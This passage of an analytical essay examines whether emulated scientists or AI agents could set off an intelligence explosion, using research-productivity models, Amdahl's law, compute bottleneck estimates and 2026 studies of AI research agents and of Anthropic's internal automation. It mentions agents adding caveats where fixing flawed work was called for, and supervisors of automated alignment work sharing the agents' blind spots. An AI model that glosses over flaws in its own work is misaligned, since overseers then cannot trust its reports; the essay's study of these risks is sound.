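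Equitable Growth raises a more basic doubt about whether exponential growth should be the standard of comparison. If a thousand researchers add the same absolute amount to a field every year, their productivity is constant in absolute terms, but percentage growth falls, so Bloom and colleagues would record a decline. The model with β equal to 1 describes exactly this situation. The right measure depends on the purpose. A doctor might reasonably count years added to people's lives, but anyone asking whether minds would improve at an accelerating pace has to measure proportional growth.

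*Draft for comment*, an essay about how readers outside economics have misunderstood the paper, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone implies stagnation. A growing number of researchers can make up for falling research productivity, as happened in the chip industry.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same evidence against the hypothesis that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, leaving those that are deeper and more wary. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, that companies spent on drug research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries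 increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%.

A proponent might reply that research is getting harder because of the researchers rather than the problems. The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that scientists need ever longer training because they have more existing knowledge to master. Thorstad accepts that this would affect artificial researchers less, and the same goes for emulated scientists. But he argues that easy discoveries are scarce because of the problem itself, whoever works on it. He is right about this. Copying trained scientists would save years of training, but the copies would still have to look for the harder discoveries.

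Thorstad also places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. With exponential growth of 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Thorstad thinks claims as strong as Bostrom's need many excellent reasons, not just a few suggestive considerations. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement, and that bottlenecks and shortages of physical resources would slow growth further.

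The point about compounding is weakened by the fact that gains from feedback also compound. If each doubling of A makes research 25% less productive but allows the workforce to do 40% more, the net effect is a 5% gain with every doubling (0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05). Moore's law, which Thorstad treats as a prime example of declining productivity, has an r far above 1. Thorstad also notes that several models in favour of an explosion already include diminishing research productivity. In effect, this addresses his objection, because the outcome in those models depends on whether feedback is strong enough to outweigh the decline, and a list of fields with declining productivity cannot settle that.

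He has the better argument about how long an acceleration would last. The hypothesis he attacks requires machines to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, so acceleration would have to continue through an enormous range. A favourable r over a few years of data gives little reason to expect that. A shorter burst that made minds ten times more capable would still be significant, but it isn't what he argues against.

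### Ramez Naam's steep curve

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in 2014 that the difficulty of designing minds may rise very steeply. In an interview for Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the Singularity?*, he said he was certain that minds more intelligent than humans are possible in principle, by design or by uploading, but thought they were much further away than enthusiasts believe. The essayist Gwern quotes the main passages of Naam's argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

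Naam compared designing a mind to computational chemistry. The computing power that a dollar buys has increased trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the problem, so a molecule ten times as large takes a hundred times as long. Naam supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, so successive AIs would not become more intelligent.

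The 70% figure assumes that an AI of intelligence 2 can do two units of work and that building a mind of intelligence N takes N² units. The AI can then build a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. But by the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could build only a mind of intelligence 1, whereas Naam began by supposing that it had built one of intelligence 2. Gwern also finds the result absurd because an AI that wanted a successor as intelligent as itself could simply make a copy.

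A second post by Naam has a more consistent version, based on a reader's spreadsheet. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises as N², that first design takes four units of work. A mind of intelligence 2 can do eight units in the same time, enough to create one of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. If every generation starts from scratch and has the same time, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and approaches a limit of 4. Naam reports that almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence leads to a ceiling.

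The ceiling depends on each mind discarding earlier work. Suppose instead that each mind starts from its predecessor's design and only has to do the additional work. Going from intelligence 10 to 11 takes 121 − 100 = 21 units of work, and going from 100 to 101 takes 201. But the mind at 100 works ten times as fast as the mind at 10, so both steps take about the same time. Intelligence rises steadily without a ceiling, although each step is a smaller percentage gain than the last. If difficulty rises with the cube of intelligence, the time per step grows in proportion to the intelligence reached. If it rises exponentially, each step takes more than twice as long as the one before, and progress soon becomes imperceptible.

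In the research model's terms, λ is 1 here and β is the exponent with which difficulty grows, so r is ½ for an N² problem. Naam is therefore right that acceleration is impossible on fixed hardware if difficulty rises more than proportionally, but the ceiling he claims is an artefact of how he set up the calculation. He had evidence that some other problems are N² or exponential, but none that designing a mind is.

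### Gwern's reply

Gwern thinks the theory of computational difficulty is a poor guide to what a mind can achieve, because it usually concerns exact answers to the worst cases of a problem. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Known methods need much more time to guarantee the best answer as the list grows. Yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A designer of minds would also be content with a very good design, without needing the best one.

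He also objects to the assumption of fixed computing power. The chart shows each additional unit of computation producing a smaller gain, which also means that each doubling of intelligence requires more computation than the last. An AI that could acquire more computers or more time could keep improving. This is true, but the limit is then money and hardware rather than intelligence, and the important question becomes how fast those can grow.

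He also argues that modest gains in ability can have large consequences, because small advantages can decide contests. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would almost never have lost a five-game match. Adding neurons to a brain also seems to bring diminishing returns. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. A human has about 113 times as many as a cat, and the extra neurons were still enough for humans to remake the planet.

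These examples show that a mind moderately better than ours could matter a great deal. They give no reason to think that improvement would accelerate, and Gwern says he does not think a singularity needs unlimited growth. He similarly argues that emulated minds, though no better than people at hard computational problems, would transform society through their numbers alone. That is plausible if there are enough of them, but the change would come from population growth rather than an intelligence explosion.

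In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, another novelist, Hertling (2014), compared the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Economists have since tried to measure some of the equivalent numbers for AI.

### Estimates for AI software

AI developers improve the algorithms they use to train and run models so that they can reach the same performance with less computing power. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems took over this research completely. Better algorithms would then let developers run more or better artificial researchers even on a fixed stock of chips, which is the feedback in the right-hand column of the earlier table. They concluded that r might well be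 high enough for progress to accelerate.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Their model also includes the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel, and the distance to the best possible software. The range for r is wide enough to allow either a rapid explosion or a quick return to ordinary growth. The two papers are not independent evidence, since both rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

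Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined this evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all give a substantial probability that r is above 1. But the data are weak, partly because staff numbers, computing power and the quality of algorithms all rose quickly over the same few years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and Whitfill also think the usual model is misspecified, so they recommend experiments instead of more curve-fitting.

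### Whether AI progress is already feeding itself

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a direct test of the feedback. They ask when AI would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that capabilities would grow faster and faster even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. This happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms)

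They estimated r from growth rates, as in the calculation for chips. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power for experiments, which makes r about 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Judging from past models, a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by a steady amount, so the last number is about 6.5 in their units.

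The middle number must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

To see how near this is, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering does not speed up every part of research.

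However, the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists several estimates. If research inputs triple every year in each case, they imply the following:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure Cunningham and colleagues use) | 1.0 | 15% |
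| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (a newer estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would already be enough for acceleration, so one better measurement could change the result. This is not good evidence that acceleration has begun, because the 9% is probably too high and research inputs may have grown faster than the table assumes.

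The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each gain in capability now helps research more than it used to. For example, they think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was worth more to researchers than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

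### From AI software to brains

None of these estimates transfers easily to emulated scientists who study the brain, mainly because calculating r requires a growth rate for A, and nobody can measure A. An AI developer can record how much computing power it takes to reach a given score and repeat the measurement next year. Neuroscientists have no comparable measure of how well they understand cognition. They can count neurons recorded or circuits mapped, but either number could double without bringing the field closer to a theory.

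Even a reliable value of r would not be enough to predict how much emulation would speed up research, because emulation would increase the workforce suddenly. r is 1 in a field where λ and β are both 0.5 and in one where both are 0.1, and the two fields look the same as long as staff numbers rise smoothly. But if the workforce increases a thousandfold at once, research in the first field becomes about 32 times as fast, and in the second only twice as fast. Copies would probably have a lower λ than an equally large group of different people, because they share their blind spots.

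Discoveries about the brain also feed back into research less directly than advances in AI do. A better training algorithm can be used right away to build the next AI researcher. If an emulated neuroscientist discovers how the hippocampus stores a memory, the discovery won't make emulated neuroscientists any more able until somebody finds a way to use it. Software that made emulations cheaper to run would enlarge the workforce at once, but the knowledge needed to write it may have little to do with how the brain produces intelligence.

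The number of new drugs per billion dollars spent has fallen, which is a discouraging sign for biology, but it is a poor measure of understanding because the cost of each drug also depends on the size of clinical trials and what regulators require. Much of biology's difficulty also comes from experiments on living tissue, which extra researchers cannot speed up.

Future research may also be easier than past difficulty suggests. A working emulation would be the test bed that Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for, and new instruments have often made new discoveries easy, as the telescope did for astronomy. The first years of work on emulated brains might therefore go much faster than the history of neuroscience suggests, until these easy discoveries also ran out.

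## What extra researchers cannot speed up

Living tissue takes as long to grow for a thousand scientists as for one, however fast they think. A step like this, which extra workers cannot shorten, is called a serial bottleneck. The research model with the exponents λ and β leaves out such steps because it assumes that more effort always speeds up research at least a little. If the study of cognition contains many serial bottlenecks, they could slow emulated scientists down even where the discoveries themselves are not especially hard.

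### More minds and faster minds

Suppose a line of research has twenty steps, and each depends on the result of the one before. Each step takes six weeks of thinking and two weeks of waiting for an experiment, so one scientist finishes in 160 weeks. A thousand copies of that scientist may also need 160 weeks, because nobody can plan step 12 until step 11 is finished.

A faster mind would shorten the project more. At five times normal speed, roughly the limit Binder estimated for today's chips, the six weeks of thinking in each step would take 1.2 weeks, and the whole project would take 64 weeks. At a thousand times normal speed, the thinking in each step would take about an hour, but the project would still last 40 weeks, nearly all of it spent waiting.

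Copies can get through a chain of experiments faster by running later experiments before the earlier results arrive. If every experiment has two possible outcomes, one team can run the first experiment while two more run the follow-ups, one for each outcome, four run the step after that, and so on. With 1,023 teams, ten steps take as long as one, and the project discards the follow-ups to outcomes that didn't occur. If every experiment has ten possible outcomes, 1,111 teams can cover only four steps. The method also requires scientists to list the outcomes in advance, which they can rarely do when the results are surprising.

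### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a fraction p of the time a job takes goes on work that can be made s times faster, while the rest stays as slow as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of research time is spent thinking, and emulated scientists could do that thinking a thousand times faster, research as a whole would become about 9.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times as fast, because the other 10% would still take as long as it does now.

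| Share of the work that speeds up | That work is 5 times faster | 32 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 24 | 91 | 100 |

The middle column uses the 32-fold speedup that a thousand times as many researchers would provide when λ is 0.5. The parallel exponent and Amdahl's law describe different obstacles. Under the exponent alone, with λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make a field a thousand times as fast. Amdahl's law sets a limit that no number of researchers can exceed, which is ten times as fast if a tenth of the work cannot speed up.

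Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seen this effect in its own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, so human review has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a case of Amdahl's law. The company could remove this bottleneck if it trusted machines to do the reviewing. Emulated scientists could review one another's work at full speed from the start, but they could not make neurons in a dish grow faster.

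The law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but scientists change their plans when one kind of work becomes much faster. If thinking took almost no time, they would reanalyse old data and put more thought into designing each experiment, so they would need fewer experiments to make the same discovery. The ceiling of ten is therefore only a starting estimate. Nobody has measured p for the study of cognition either, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

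### Which experiments could run in software

Emulation would let neuroscientists run some of their experiments in software. They could restart an emulated brain from a saved state, so the same subject could attempt a problem once with a circuit silenced and once with it intact, without the first attempt affecting the second. These experiments would also run at the emulation's speed. If it ran five times as fast as a biological brain, a study that followed someone through five years of learning a profession could finish in one year.

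An emulation can only reveal the effects of mechanisms that its builders included. If they left out a slow chemical signal that matters for learning, no amount of work on the emulation alone would show what the signal does. Researchers would have to notice that emulated people learn differently from living ones, then study living tissue to find out why.

| Question | Where scientists could test it | What sets the shortest time |
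|---|---|---|
| What does a circuit contribute to reasoning? | An emulation with the circuit silenced | Minutes or hours of the subject's time, divided by the emulation's speed |
| How do connections change over weeks? | Living neurons, then an emulation that includes the new rule | One to three months to grow each batch of neurons |
| How does a brain wire itself before birth? | Growing tissue | Months of growth |
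| Does a new learning rule produce a more capable mind? | An artificial network | Training time, which depends on computing power |

If a theory of cognition is mainly about how an adult brain's circuits produce thought, most of the work would fall in the top row and p could be very high. But a theory of how a brain learns or develops would depend on work in the two middle rows, which can go no faster than tissue grows.

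Emulated subjects need the same computers as emulated scientists, so software experiments reduce the number of scientists a project can run. Suppose a project has a million H100 chips and each emulation needs 20,000, a figure within Binder's range. The project can then run 50 emulations. If all 50 are scientists, there are no subjects to study. If progress is proportional to the number of scientists times the number of subjects, the best division is 25 of each, which gives 25 × 25 = 625, compared with 40 × 10 = 400 for 40 scientists and 10 subjects. Even at five times normal speed, an experiment with 600 trials of ten hours each would then occupy all 25 subjects for two days.

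### How far thinking can replace computing

How much a shortage of experiments would matter depends on how well scientists can make up for it by thinking harder. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion. On a single taxi shift, for example, an extra driver without a taxi carries no passengers. If σ is high, one input can largely replace the other.

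The usual formula combines computing power K and labour L into effective research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing. Suppose γ is ½, K stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. Effective effort roughly doubles if σ is ½, rises about 32-fold if σ is 1 (where the formula becomes the square root of KL), and rises 266-fold if σ is 2. When σ is ½, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, with γ as the share of the work that extra labour cannot speed up. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computers puts a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve.

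In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when the returns ratio is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, but then human researchers could already have set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so in their model the prospects for an explosion depend mostly on σ.

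Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more computing per employee. They obtained a σ of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing.

They then considered that researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Those models have grown so quickly that each test now costs more, even though each calculation costs less. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

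| Data used | σ with raw computing power | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing costs | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these checks as qualitatively similar, but in the last row the estimate for raw computing power falls just below 1, the threshold on which their conclusion depends. The data are also rough. The staff counts do not separate researchers from salespeople. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the frontier estimate more than the raw computing estimate, because it holds constant the number of frontier experiments, one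 of the two inputs whose trade-off the calculation is supposed to measure. I would not put much weight on either estimate, but it is useful to know that two reasonable descriptions of the same companies lead to opposite conclusions.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones, and the same question applies to brains. If scientists can learn what they need from a piece of cortex with a million neurons, they can run about 86,000 such tests on the computers that one whole-brain emulation would need, and choosing the tests carefully would help a lot. But if cognition appears only when the whole brain is working, every experiment needs as much computing power as an emulated scientist.

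Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour as a possible bottleneck alongside computing power, since AI may be able to help with only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a share of tasks that only people can do, which shrinks as AI becomes more capable. For emulated scientists, that share would be close to zero from the start, apart from laboratory work that needs hands. This would give them an advantage over AI systems that can do only part of a scientist's job. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which emulated scientists would still face.

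### A workforce of copies

Copies would be poor at checking one another's work because they share blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time. Ten reviewers who miss it independently will all do so in about six cases out of a million. If the ten are copies and miss it because of something the original never learned, they will all miss it in 30% of cases, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

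Statisticians have a formula for the value of partly independent opinions. If N people estimate the same quantity and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

fully independent ones. A thousand estimates with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about 9.9 independent ones, and no number of further copies could bring the total above ten. These are the same figures as in the example of Amdahl's law, because the two formulas are identical once ρ takes the place of 1 − p. Shared error limits a group's judgement just as a fixed delay limits its speed. The formula covers only work in which people judge the same question, though. A thousand copies who each map a different circuit do a thousand circuits' worth of mapping.

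Copies might also repeat one another's work, since they would tend to find the same idea promising. A coordinator can largely prevent this by assigning different ideas to different teams. Blind spots are harder to correct because the coordinator, if also a copy, has them too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI agents do safety research whose results are hard to check, the agents and the people supervising them may miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong answer.

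Coordination takes time as well. If a thousand teams each write one page a day and a page takes two minutes to read, reading one day's output takes 33 hours. Faster minds do not solve this, because the teams also write faster. But copies of the same mind begin with the same memories and vocabulary, so they have less to explain to one another, at least until their work takes them in different directions.

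### AI agents with a score to beat

Nobody can test a workforce of emulated scientists, but companies now run many AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers and programming environments. Copies of the same model resemble copies of the same person in some ways, and researchers have begun to measure what these model copies can do.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to correct in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it to a separate program for scoring.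 It then posted the result on a forum the other four could read.

Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model.

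Copies can converge strongly, as the agents did. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers over others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, where these approaches dominate. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods declined slightly, so the sameness did little visible harm. When a judge rejected unoriginal proposals, the agents found methods that scored as well or better on the main tests. In a separate behavioural test, the new methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents closed 23% of the gap to a perfect sycophancy score with the forum and 17% without it, but each figure comes from a single run.

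Short experiments made this rate of progress possible. If every training run had taken three months, as a batch of cultured neurons does, five agents would have needed seven and a half years to try 150 methods. Hundreds of agents could have tried them all in three months, but none could have learned from another's result. Chen and colleagues expect a milder version of this problem in their own field, since some failures may show up only when a model works for days at a time.

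### AI agents without one

A theory of cognition has no score that a program could check every half hour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model meets data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments to write its own paper. The original researchers then graded it.

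The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders thought their opening ideas were reasonable. But the agents judged poorly what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no solution of that kind existed. Automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

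A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget in just over two days but failed in similar ways. The evidence is still thin, covering only two questions and models that newer ones have surpassed. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already sceptical of rapid self-improvement. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is still informative because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. The model did well in parallel search when a program could identify good answers, but badly in open-ended research, where it had to judge for itself whether it was on the right track.

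### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

The largest reported use of AI agents for research is at Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on its most-used internal research platform. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic also said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

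These figures are self-reported, and Claude helped produce them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels. Claude then investigated how much AI did in each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If 26% of the original working time fell to zero and the rest stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

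Anthropic's published estimates of speed were also modest. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which did not establish a doubling. On 5 November, after about eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, the evaluation organisation METR gave a higher figure. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

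METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also found that the work still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant.

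Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier survey, METR (2026) had explained that such answers tend to be too high because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Even a real twelvefold gain would be consistent with a 1.9-fold acceleration if it applied to only 52% of the work and the rest had not changed. It would also be consistent if all the work gained equally and λ were about 0.26. The published figures fit both explanations, but the difference matters because a fixed bottleneck would soon stop further gains, while a low λ would only make them smaller.

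METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, along with much other evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the view that extra research labour achieves nothing without extra computing, but only weakly, since Anthropic's stock of computers was still growing.

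### How agents differ from emulated scientists

The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe may not carry over to emulations. A project would scan scientists who had shown good judgement over whole careers, and an accurate emulation would keep that judgement. If its builders had solved long-term learning, it would also remember last month's failed experiment. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study instead started each round afresh with a file of notes. But a language model has read far more than any person could, and an emulated scientist would still get tired and need motivation.

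Emulations of people from different laboratories might converge less than the agents, though copies of a single person could be as uniform as the agents or more so. Emulations and agents would have to wait equally long for tissue to grow. Shortages of computing power would be much worse for emulations. On Binder's figures, the chips needed for fewer than 30 emulations could run Anthropic's 30,000 agents.

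## Improving emulated minds without understanding them

Farmers bred maize with larger and larger ears for thousands of years without knowing that genes existed. An emulation project could try to improve minds the same way, by changing a copy, testing it, keeping whatever helps and copying the result. If this works, it produces better minds without a theory of cognition, and the complexity brake at step 3 matters much less. The method requires helpful changes that are common enough to find and large enough to be useful.

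### One round of the loop

Each round begins with a saved copy of an emulated scientist. Researchers run two versions of it, one unchanged and one with a single alteration, such as a slightly stronger response to some chemical signal. Both versions attempt the same problems. If the altered one reliably does better, it becomes the new starting point and the project copies it to all its computers. Otherwise, the researchers go back to the saved copy.

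An emulation project can record every modelled cell, undo any change and run as many copies side by side as its hardware allows. Nobody can experiment on a living person this way. Electrodes reach only a tiny share of a person's neurons, and surgeons cannot put back tissue they have removed.

Starting both runs from the same saved copy also makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose an alteration raises ability by a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 points on an IQ scale. People differ so much that an ordinary trial would need about 400 volunteers in each of two groups to detect this reliably. Copies start out identical, so the only noise in the comparison is chance variation between runs. If chance makes the difference between two runs vary by 0.3 standard deviations, about 20 pairs of runs are enough. The result may hold only for the scanned person, but that is the person the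 project intends to copy.

The search could still be expensive. Suppose one alteration in a thousand brings a 3-point gain, and each run takes ten hours of the subject's time. To include about 20 helpful alterations, the project would have to test 20,000, with 20 runs each, for a total of 4 million hours of emulated time. On Binder's figures, a million H100 chips could run about 50 emulations at five times normal speed, so the tests would take 22 months and cost $32 billion. If emulations needed a thousandth of the computing power, the same chips could finish in 16 hours for $32 million. As many as 500 useless alterations would also seem to help by chance, so the researchers would have to retest every alteration that did well, but this would add little to the cost.

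Twenty independent gains of 3 IQ points would add up to 60, enough to take a very able scientist beyond the range of any IQ test. But nobody knows whether one alteration in a thousand would help, or whether gains found separately would still work when combined.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene makes a general case for this approach in *Embracing competitive developments*. Emulation would give researchers access to every operation behind a mind's functions, so they could try gradual, tentative changes to its abilities and even to what it finds rewarding. But he cautions that human intelligence may be so finely balanced for the niche in which it evolved that most modifications would endanger survival, and that a mind without fixed drives might become nihilistic and passive. For example, an emulated scientist might become cleverer but lose all interest in research. Saved copies would let the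 project recover from such failures, but Koene's abstract gives no estimate of how much small steps could achieve.

### From faster minds to new architectures

The possible changes require very different amounts of knowledge about how the brain produces intelligence. The table starts with those that require the least.

| Change | What researchers need to know | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How to run the same model faster | The mind's abilities stay the same |
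| Selection among people | Who does the best work | The best person available |
| Simulated drugs | Which cells a drug affects, and how | Trade-offs built into the brain |
| Parameter tuning | Which settings of the model affect thought | Side effects |
| Added neurons | Where they go and how they connect | The new cells have to learn |
| Evolutionary search | How to score the results | The number of trials and the quality of the score |
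| Redesigned architecture | A theory of cognition | Whether anyone can find one |

Evolutionary search takes little theory to run, but it is far down the list because it could make changes that nobody would know how to choose.

Selecting the best people to emulate can bring only a limited improvement. If IQ follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people chosen at random will score about 149 on average, and the best of a million about 173. Searching a thousand times as many people adds only 24 points, and selection cannot go beyond the best person alive. Laboratories already select their scientists, so the improvement over today's researchers would be smaller still.

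Drugs seem to offer little more. Trials of stimulants in healthy, rested adults have found average gains of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is the gain assumed in the example above. Researchers could do somewhat better with an emulation by applying a simulated drug to only one region. They would need either a model detailed enough to include whatever the drug acts on or enough knowledge of the drug's effects to imitate them.

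Tuning the model's parameters could alter processes that no drug affects cleanly. In 1999, neuroscientists gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor that helps strengthen connections between neurons. The mice learned and remembered better in several tests, but later experiments found that they were also more sensitive to lasting pain. This is encouraging evidence that changing a single parameter can matter, though improving a mouse's memory is far short of improving a scientist's ability to do research.

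The nearest evidence on adding neurons comes from natural variation in brain size. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) cites a correlation of about 0.4 between people's brain size and their cognitive capacity. The standard deviation of adult brain volume is roughly 10%, so if size itself caused the whole difference, a brain 10% larger would add about 6 IQ points. A large analysis from 2015 found a correlation of only 0.24, which would mean fewer than 4 points. We can infer little from either figure about the effect of doubling a brain's size. New cells in an adult emulation would also start without any of the scientist's knowledge, and they might disturb the connections that store it.

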